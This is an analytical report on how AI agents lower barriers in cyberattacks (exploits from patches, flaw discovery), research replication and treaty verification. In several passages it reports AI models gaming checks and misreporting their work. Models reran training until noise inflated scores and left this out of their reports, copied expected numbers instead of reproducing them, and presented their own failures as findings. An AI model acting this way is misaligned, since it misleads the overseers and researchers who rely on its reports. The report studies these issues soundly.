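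*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes real attacks on OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR on November 8 and set up decoy systems in seven countries. Attackers began exploiting five flaws on the decoys within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws appeared in the US government's catalog.

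Baines's figures don't show whether these attackers used AI, and some flaws are so simple that a competent person could exploit them in a day without it. Either way, a clinic that planned to update at the end of the month would have been too late.

So far, the evidence that agents can build exploits from patches is much stronger than the evidence that criminals are using them to do so. Counts of published exploits don't settle whether criminals are doing this, because AI also produces fake exploits. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that by mid-August VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, equal to 87 percent of its total for all of 2025. VulnCheck most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit code.

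### What still slows attackers down

Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and that OpenAI's public models have safeguards that AISI had turned off. That protection may not last. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months. AISI warns that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's later jump.

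An attacker also needs to find a vulnerable system. The OpenEMR attacks suggest that this takes little time when such systems are reachable from the internet. It is harder when the software runs inside a company's network, where an outsider can't see which version is installed.

The exploit then has to reach the target. The Windows exploits in Xiao and colleagues' study are useless to someone without access to the machine. Criminals increasingly divide up this work. Kutscher reports that one group often breaks in and passes the access to another, and that the median time before the second group took over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. So a group with a good exploit may not need to break in itself.

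Many attackers don't need an exploit. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, exploits were the most common way in, but they accounted for only 32 percent of intrusions. Attackers also tricked people over the phone (11 percent) or used access from an earlier break-in. If attackers can easily deceive a help desk, making exploits easier to build changes little. This may be one reason why easier exploit development hasn't yet produced a matching rise in exploited flaws.

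An attacker who gets in also has to avoid detection. The security company Irregular tests this skill, along with attacking networks and exploiting flaws, in 22 short challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of them at least once and did better overall than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On complete attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard challenges that involve finding new flaws in real systems, it was 39 percent, compared with 17 percent, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

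The need to avoid detection protects defenders only if someone is watching. In Mandiant's cases, the median intruder had been in the network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about a twentieth of that time. A company with a good security team might still stop an agent partway, but one that reads its alerts once a week probably wouldn't.

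### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Agents also find previously unknown flaws, and defenders can use them to find such flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos models for this purpose. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

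The models find flaws much faster than people can check them, and maintainers fix them more slowly still. By November 2 the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had released fixes for 629 of those flaws, or about 12 percent.

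VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts fewer fixes. It counts 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a separate list on the same site, only 15 more than in early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that 4,866 other entries had been reported to maintainers. By the ledger's figures, maintainers have fixed about 4 percent of the reported flaws. The dashboard's 629 is probably closer to the real total because it includes any fix that maintainers have released, but by either count, thousands of reported flaws remain open.

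VulnCheck calls the result a "staggering failure" and compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also says that Anthropic's numbers don't support part of the criticism, and notes that the dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck has a stronger complaint about duplicates, of which it counted 1,670 in the ledger in November and only two in September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that many of the company's reports duplicated its other findings.

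The checking is slow because it needs skilled people. Anthropic said in October that its bottleneck was human capacity to validate the findings, and it began offering maintainers free scans that they could check themselves. It also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Both practices remove Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

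Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had dealt with or published by early November, he rejected 19 as not security flaws, rated six as minor and had yet to judge nine. VulnCheck thinks this casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real, but that figure covers findings that outside experts had already examined, and it counts a flaw as real even if the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. Stenberg's experience is a better guide to how much work unchecked reports create. If more than half are wrong, a maintainer who spends an hour on each needs over two hours on average to find one real flaw, before starting to fix it.

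An unfixed flaw becomes an N-day only once it is public. Before then, attackers with similar models may still find it independently, and the 1,670 duplicates show how often separate searches lead to the same flaw. A long queue of unpublished reports is therefore still a risk. However, attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

### What defenders gain

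Defenders have some advantages over attackers because they can read their own source code, test without hiding, and fix a flaw before anyone else knows about it. Anthropic reports that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These reports come from a company that sells the model, but Hinton reports a similar increase at Microsoft, whose releases went from fixing an average of about 100 flaws a month before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

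Patrick Garrity, who compiles VulnCheck's figures and is one of Glasswing's harshest critics, still thinks frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do. His figures for the first half of 2026 support this view. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general.

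That conclusion is about discovery, but finding more flaws can make the patch gap more dangerous. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and attackers would find five of them in the next year. If AI finds all 100 and the developer publishes fixes, a customer who installs the update at once is safe from all of them. A customer who never installs it goes from facing five dangerous flaws to facing up to 100, because each published fix shows attackers where to look.

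Most of the benefit therefore goes to people whose software updates quickly. Mozilla has started releasing small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month, which shortens the period when a fix is public but not yet available to users. Agents can also help with the slow parts of patching, such as testing whether an update breaks a company's own programs. A vendor could have an agent try to exploit each flaw before releasing the patch, and base its severity rating on the result instead of on how hard the flaw would be for a person to exploit.

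The surge in patches may not last. Talos expects the number of newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code, although developers keep writing new code, much of it with AI. Xiao and colleagues recommend reducing the number of flaws by moving important programs to memory-safe languages such as Rust. The cheaper translation that made the Bun project possible would help.

Medical devices, factory control systems and cheap internet-connected gadgets will benefit least. Many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or by the manufacturer, and Xiao and colleagues expect them to become more exposed as exploits become easier to build. Their owners could once count on most attackers lacking the skill to use an old flaw. Without that protection, they have to either separate the device from the rest of the network to keep attackers from reaching it, or replace it.

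## Replicating research and doing without scarce experts

Just as a published patch shows attackers where to look for a flaw, a published paper shows outsiders that something works and usually how. Replicating a result means obtaining it again, with or without the original code and data, and this used to take skilled people a lot of time. Journals, AI companies and governments have all made choices that rely on this difficulty. How much agents reduce it depends on what they start with.

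| Task | What the agent starts with | Choice that relies on the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning supplied code | The code and data | How many papers a journal checks, and whether a developer publishes its code |
| Rebuilding a method | The paper, and often the data | Publishing a paper but keeping the code or trained model private |
| Recovering withheld details | A partial description, or only the knowledge that something works | Staged release and unpublished methods |
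| Producing a new result | A problem that nobody has solved | Limits on what researchers may work on, and for whom |

Under staged release, a developer first gives a tool to a few approved users, or publishes only part of it, and releases it fully later if nothing goes wrong. The delay helps only if outsiders can't build an equivalent in the meantime. An agent's success at rerunning existing code is weak evidence of whether they can, because the agent already has the code that the developer would have withheld.

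### Rerunning supplied code

Code that worked for its author often fails for other people. It may look for files in a folder that existed only on the author's computer, or need a library that has changed since.

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can deal with such problems. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, an agent gets a paper's code and data and has to install whatever the code needs, run it, and answer questions about the results. In 2024 the best agent solved about 20 percent of the tasks at this level.

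The later history of that score shows the risk of relying on a single number, since the same model can score very differently depending on its agent software and the grading. In late 2025 the benchmark's team tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the team's own agent software, CORE-Agent, and got 42 percent. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the compiler project, then tried the same model in Claude Code and got 78 percent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that a manual check also found grading problems in nine tasks. In eight, the grader had rejected correct answers, some of them over tiny rounding differences. The ninth was impossible because its data was no longer online. Correcting these problems raised the score to 95 percent.

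The better software was also cheaper. According to the project's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, running all 45 tasks cost $87 with Claude Code and at least $153 with CORE-Agent at its best score. Based on scores from before the grading corrections, each solved task cost about $2.50 with Claude Code and $8 with CORE-Agent.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, looked for errors in the other direction and found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer the agent could read from an existing file without running anything. After they removed or repaired these and other faulty tasks, the best agent still solved all 39 tasks in the new version, and the next four each solved 38. The best agents also solved all 19 tasks in a separate set, drawn mostly from physics and engineering. Results still depended heavily on the software used to run the model. GPT-5.4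 solved 95 percent of the 39 tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex and 51 percent when run in CORE-Agent, although CORE-Agent got the perfect score with Claude Opus 4.6.

Real papers can be harder to reproduce than the tasks in the original benchmark, which left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run and asks for selected results rather than everything in a paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, without tidying the papers' original files. Claude Code got 93.4 percent of the tasks right, but completed every task correctly for only 78 percent of the papers. Codex got 62.1 percent of the tasks right and completed every task correctly for 35.8 percent of the papers. It ran GPT-5.3-Codex, which had solved 97.4 percent of Nadgir and colleagues' tasks, so a high score on one set of papers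 doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

A lack of programming skill is no longer much of an obstacle to replicating a paper with public code and data. This is mostly good news, because the same obstacle has let errors survive. Human checks cost an average of $365 per study at ten leading economics journals, so nobody checks most papers. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an AI system that reran the files behind 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. These flags are not confirmed errors, and if a person needed an hour to check each flagged article, checking them all would take more than a year and a half of full-time work.

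### Human, AI-assisted and AI-led teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, cite the $365 figure from earlier research on the cost of such checks. They also ran a trial for the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published social science. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a paper and look for mistakes in its code. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves.

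| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from a 2024 trial with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in which people had to move files and error messages between ChatGPT and their own computers when its built-in tools failed. Claude Code's result of 78 percent of papers without human help is a better guide to 2026, although it was tested on different papers.

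More troublingly, AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. Models have since become much better. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) estimates that the best models caught about 30 percent of errors in early 2025 and 99 percent in July 2026, in test cases with a single error each. The 99 percent figure doesn't count false alarms. It also comes from models working alone, so people may still read code less carefully when an AI helps them.

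Nadgir and colleagues ran a smaller trial with newer tools. Five of the researchers, all with degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. They made 50 attempts, 25 of them with Codex. The attempts without Codex took about 2.1 times as long, and five of them ran into the three-hour limit. None of the attempts with Codex reached the limit, and in 19 of them Codex did all the work after a person had started it. The researchers didn't check the answers against an independent standard, so the trial is better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

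An agent can also report a match it never obtained. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code identified all ten as impossible when it had only the files. When it also had the published paper, its success rate on these tasks fell to 63 percent, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper. A journal that uses agents as checkers should therefore withhold the published results from them until they have finished.

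### Rebuilding a method from a paper

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) took such precautions in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They chose 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. They gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but not the original code, the results or the paper itself, so the agents had to write the analysis from scratch. The original programs averaged 5,324 lines.

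With the three best agents, more than 85 percent of the estimated effects had the same direction as in the paper, compared with about half expected from guessing. On a stricter measure, more than 70 percent of the estimates fell within the original's margin of error. Most failures came from incomplete descriptions of the methods in the papers rather than from the agents' own mistakes. For this kind of research, keeping the code private offers little protection if the data and a good description are published.

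Papers in other fields are harder to replicate. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, required agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code and running the experiments. The graders broke the papers down into 8,316 small requirements, many of which the papers' authors had helped to define. The best agent scored 21 percent in the first tests. Alizadeh and colleagues report that on part of the benchmark, human experts scored 41 percent and the best agent 27 percent. The best models scored under 20 percent on *ReplicationBench* (2025), a later benchmark covering astrophysics papers that rely on existing data and computation. These scores are from models that are now several generations old.

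The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In March the best agent in *PRBench* (2026) scored 34 percent on 30 physics papers, and no agent reproduced a whole paper. The agents understood the methods fairly well but usually got the numbers wrong.

*PaperBenchX* (2026), a more recent test, covers several sciences. An agent must submit a program that regenerates the evidence for a paper's claim in the software its field uses. The testers rerun the program from a clean start and grade its output rather than the agent's report. According to a Chinese press report, 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), the best of the ten setups used GPT-6 Astra and fully reproduced 13 of 93 papers, or 14 percent.

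PaperBench gives credit for partial work, while the 14 percent counts only complete successes, so the difference doesn't mean agents have become worse since PaperBench. Even a small error rate on individual steps leaves many papers incomplete. The count of complete successes is more relevant for a novice, who needs the agent to finish the job, but an expert who can fix the last few mistakes gets a lot of value from an agent that rarely finishes alone.

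Training a model for replication also helps. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describes Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its tasks require an agent to recreate a figure from a paper without seeing the original, with limited time and computing. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including in fields outside its training. The developer Inherent's account, published under the same title (2026), adds that the 310 tasks come from 100 papers and that the leading agents still fall well short of a perfect score. Inherent built both the model and the test. Faraday also delegates coding to other agents, so its size understates the computing it needs. Still, an assessor shouldn't treat a general-purpose model's score as the limit of what a determined group could achieve.

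### When the method is secret

These results don't show that agents can rebuild everything a laboratory keeps to itself. A public paper provides the idea, a result to aim for, and often the data. It also gives people confidence that the work will pay off, so they keep going after failed attempts. A company that announces a model's test scores but hides how it trained the model gives outsiders only the result to aim for and that confidence. If it announces nothing, outsiders may not know there is anything to look for.

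Some developers of biological AI tools, such as models that predict the structure of proteins or design new molecules, publish only part of a tool's method or data, either to protect their business or to limit misuse. Managed access, where the developer decides who may use the tool, depends on outsiders being unable to make their own copy. In October 2026 AISI presented ReproBAIT, a test of whether coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that if agents can reconstruct a closed tool from what is public, the controls on the original may no longer prevent misuse. AISI expects agents to get better at this.

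That reasoning applies most directly to a tool that its developer has only partly described. Kohler and colleagues' agents failed mainly where papers had left something out by accident, so deliberate omissions should cause at least as much trouble. But an agent can try several ways of filling a gap, so how much an omission hinders it depends on the resources each try takes.

If a description omits five choices, each with four plausible options, there are 1,024 possible combinations. An agent that can test each one for $2 could test them all for about $2,000. If each test requires a $100,000 training run, the same search costs about $102 million. A skilled researcher or a good agent would skip most of the combinations, but the second search would still be far more expensive. Neither search could identify the original combination without a published result to compare against.

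A competitor doesn't always need the original method, though, because an equally good one will do. The best evidence comes from FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its developers took the code behind 48 computer science papers, deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution, and asked agents to write something better. The agents had five hours and no internet access. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 tasks (58 percent) and GPT-6 Astra beat it on 22.

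Those agents had a large advantage over someone facing a real secret. Everything the missing code depended on was still in place, and someone had already found a problem that had a better solution. The papers were also public, so the models may have seen the ideas in training. The result suggests that keeping one component secret does little to protect a company if the rest of its program is public and a quick test can show whether a replacement works.

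Secrecy is more effective when a rival lacks something an agent can't write. A rival that works out how a laboratory trained its model still needs the training data and enough chips, just as a Chinese firm still needs chips after moving its software off CUDA. A biological tool might depend on years of private laboratory measurements. Staged release can provide useful time in these cases, but the developer should say which missing piece is causing the delay. If the missing piece is only a few weeks of programming, the delay will probably be short.

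### Producing new results

A test of replication has a known answer. *NatureBench* (2026) distinguishes this kind of rediscovery from matching or beating the best published result. The evidence doesn't rule out new research by an agent that can't reliably repeat old research.

量子位 points out that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours, shortly before GPT-6 Astra failed to reproduce 80 of 93 papers. Software can check a mathematical proof step by step. A physics simulation has no such check, and its output can match the published number by luck even when the underlying model is wrong. An agent can therefore find it easier to produce a new result that can be reliably tested than to reproduce an old one that can't.

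Examples from economics are more modest. Besides rerunning code, Schwartz and colleagues' system found a way to speed up a calculation more than tenfold in 496 articles, with similar or better accuracy. It also extended the original analysis in 923 articles. The researchers judged that these extensions fit the original articles' aims and assumptions, which is a lower standard than importance. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

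AI research is exposed to automation because much of it can be tested quickly. Timing a kernel shows whether it runs faster, and a small training run shows within hours whether a change helped at that scale. But it is harder to score decisions about which experiments are worth running, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Agents could therefore take over much of a laboratory's work before they can replace the people who choose its direction.

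### Scarce researchers and Barnett's argument

The number of people who can choose that direction matters to proposals for limiting AI development. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, asks whether governments could still stop the most dangerous kinds of AI development if they decided to. He considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computing, with inspectors to monitor large groups of chips.

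Better training methods would weaken such a limit, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, it would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one, assuming training took equally long. Inspectors can find a building with 11,000 chips, but 28 would fit almost anywhere. Barnett therefore thinks an agreement meant to last more than a few months would also have to restrict some research.

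Research is harder to inspect than hardware. Barnett suggests that inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is more practical while few people can advance the frontier, since a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret program unnoticed. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 people had the necessary skill and a secret program needed 50, one in 20 would disappear from public research. If agents enabled 100,000 people to do the work, only one in 2,000 would.

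Barnett argues that this check would become far less effective if AI systems could automate AI research. The shortage of researchers is a latent constraint, because nobody created it to make treaties easier to verify and no treaty would preserve it.

The check has weaknesses even without AI. Barnett acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programs. He also doesn't say how many people belong to the group. Its size depends on what counts as advancing the frontier, and a talented researcher from another field might be able to join it within a year or two.

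Even partial automation can cause a problem. If researchers spend 80 percent of their time on programming and running experiments, and agents take over all of that work, each researcher could handle five times as many projects. A secret program that needed 50 researchers would then need only 10. It would still need enough chips to run all the experiments, so a shortage of computing could prevent much of the gain.

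Barnett disputes how reassuring that is. A model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but a copy of the finished model runs on a few. He thinks models that can automate AI research could make rapid progress just by running, without large-scale training. This is the least certain step in the argument, because nobody has shown how far such models could get without large experiments to test their ideas. Monitoring large data centers could reveal the research only if it depends on large experiments.

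### How much of the research AI already does

Evidence from inside the laboratories is limited and comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) placed all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, though it rated them High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. This is some evidence that AI had not replaced OpenAI's researchers by then, but the rating doesn't show what share of the work the models did. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

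Individual projects suggest that AI can do a very large share of the engineering. When Anthropic moved one of its models to AMD's chips, Claude Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels, a job that used to occupy scarce specialists. But people still decided that the port was worthwhile and what would count as success, so the model's share of the kernels overstates its share of Anthropic's research. Counting lines of code would exaggerate in the same way, because the few decisions that people still make may determine whether the rest of the work is useful.

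To judge Barnett's argument, an outside observer would need measures such as how many researchers a laboratory needs for a given amount of progress, compared with a year earlier, or how much progress continues when people stop directing the agents for a week or a month. A laboratory could measure both, and either would be more informative about a secret program than the share of code that AI writes.

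Rules that keep experts from working for a rival depend on the same scarcity. They may stop a particular person from changing jobs, but they are less effective when experts can write down what they know for an agent to use, as Alibaba's engineers did with their library of kernels. Some knowledge is hard to write down, though, especially when it involves working with one's hands.

### Skill in the laboratory

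Difficult laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, such as how to handle cells and how to notice that an experiment is going wrong. A shortage of this knowledge has limited who can do the work. Written tests are a poor measure of whether AI lets more people do it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how access to language models affects novices' performance in real laboratory work. The research organization Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked on biology tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

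The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial could have missed a moderate benefit because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to succeed. They calculate that, at the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect, but weaker evidence that they had none.

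The trial ended in August 2025, so it can't show what current models would do. Models released since then may give better advice or interpret photographs of an experiment more accurately, and participants might be better at using them after another year of practice. A new trial still might not find a benefit, because better advice may not teach someone to carry it out. The trial also tested novices, so it doesn't measure how much a trained biologist would gain.

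Part of the problem is that such trials are slow. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that companies released four leading models while this trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, including preparation. The researcher proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from the companies' release schedules, and testing several models in each. Adding another model costs comparatively little, because most of the expense is in recruiting people and setting up the laboratory.

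## Which difficulties fall first

Agents can now rerun most papers that come with their code and data, but a 2025 trial found that AI models did not clearly help novices do laboratory work. Most other difficulties are between these two. Someone with many rules to review should start with the ones whose difficulty agents will probably remove first, and what the early cases have in common can help identify them.

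### Signs that a difficulty will fall early

Agents are likely to remove most of a task's difficulty soon if:

- a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded
- documents, source code or a working example describe the target
- all the work happens on a computer
- a failed attempt costs little and does no lasting damage
- nobody else has to agree before the work starts or the result goes into use
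- the work needs no scarce physical input, such as advanced chips or laboratory samples

Turning a published fix into an exploit meets all six conditions if the attacker can already reach a vulnerable machine, while manufacturing an advanced chip meets hardly any.

The need for permission or physical inputs can stop easy digital work from producing the outcome that a rule is meant to prevent, but it doesn't affect whether an agent can do that work. The best single predictor of whether an agent can do a task is whether the result can be checked automatically.

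### What an automatic check does

Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. If people have to do the scoring, the model gets far less practice. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who considers verifiability the most predictive feature of a task. Karpathy says the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive a reward for success. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to solve. Such tasks suit this kind of training well.

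The check also helps after training. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time. Without checks, it completes the whole job correctly only 12 percent of the time. If a program checks every step and the agent gets up to three independent tries at each, the same model gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and the whole job right 98 percent of the time. yegonkim notes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that an agent can also create checks for parts of a problem while it works. For example, an agent translating an old program can record the program's outputs and use them to test the translation.

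Before coding agents were much use, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* about which parts of their work AI would take over. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They were right about engineering, but AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, which takes plenty of ideas. Software can check a proof, so we can probably predict what AI will take over better by asking whether a program can check the result than by asking whether the work seems routine or creative.

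### When a passing score misleads

An agent can pass a test without doing what its user wanted. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes that agents wrote for a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. A score of 60 percent could mean that only about 30 percent of the repairs were good enough to use. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

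Halving every score would also be a mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that some coding tests are too strict because a developer wrote them to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution can fail.

Retries also make noisy tests less reliable. Suppose a useless training method has a 5 percent chance of looking like an improvement in any one run. After 20 runs, the chance that at least one looks good is 64 percent. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that two leading models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, although their own reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results. One model's report barely mentioned the repeated runs and the other's left them out, so the researchers had to check everything themselves.

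A high success rate at building exploits deserves more weight than a high score on a general coding test, because an exploit either takes control of the test machine or doesn't, which makes success much harder to fake.

### A proposed order

In the table, "measured" means researchers or companies have tried the task itself. "Inferred" means the placement follows from the six conditions or from evidence about similar tasks, and "disputed" means serious evidence supports a different placement.

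| Place | Difficulty | Basis | What would change the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rerunning a paper's supplied code and data | Measured | Frequent failures on ordinary papers outside the benchmarks |
| First | Building an exploit from a published fix | Measured in tests, inferred for real attacks | Current models failing on nearly all new patches |
| Next | Translating software that has good tests | Measured | Serious faults appearing months after rewrites pass their tests |
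| Next | Porting software so that it gives correct answers | Measured for common operations, inferred for most complete models | Agents continuing to fail on the specialized operations that new models need |
| Later | Matching the speed of hand-tuned software | Disputed | Many companies repeating Anthropic's fast port, which would move this earlier |
| Later | Moving large training systems to other chips | Inferred | A company training a leading model within weeks of switching chips |
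| Last | Research judgment | Disputed | Experts accepting agents' work on open-ended questions |
| Last | Tacit physical skill | Inferred for current models | A new trial in which AI clearly helps novices finish laboratory tasks |
| Last | Chip production | Inferred | Chinese output of advanced chips growing much faster than forecasts suggest |

Exploits belong in the first group despite agents' lower success rate at building them. Agents passed 91 percent of hidden tests when they translated small projects, but Claude Mythos Preview built full exploits for fewer than half of the patches in Anthropic's study. An attacker may need only one exploit that works once, while a company's new payroll program has to work every month. The difficulties are ordered by when each is likely to stop protecting a rule, which can happen while agents still fail most of the time.

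Code translation could move earlier in the order, since the Bun rewrite took only 11 days and has survived months of daily use. But Bun had a large test suite and a developer who knew the program well. A bank with an undocumented COBOL system and few tests has neither advantage, so translation there belongs among the later difficulties.

The evidence on performance tuning is mixed. Agents can time a program automatically, which suggests that this difficulty should fall early, and Anthropic's port to AMD chips took about three days. But in Alibaba's test, the best agents' kernels were still far from the chip's limit on the operations that used the most computing time. One explanation is that an agent can time a single kernel in seconds but needs many scarce chips to measure a whole system's performance. If so, tuning for one machine will soon be about as easy for agents as translation, while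 large training systems, where failed attempts are expensive, will remain difficult.

### The dispute over research judgment

Where research judgment belongs in this order matters most for Barnett's argument about monitoring researchers, and it is also the least settled. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both.

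The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their group are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

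Owen and Bye's test supports the same conclusion. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one to make any real progress, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have memorized the published method and still didn't match it. So finding the idea wasn't the only obstacle. Every experiment took a lot of computing and produced noisy results, which made it hard for the agents to learn from failures.

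Agents show a similar pattern on more ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks like those done by employees of the research group Epoch AI. The leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch AI did drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

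The strongest evidence on the other side comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

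The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

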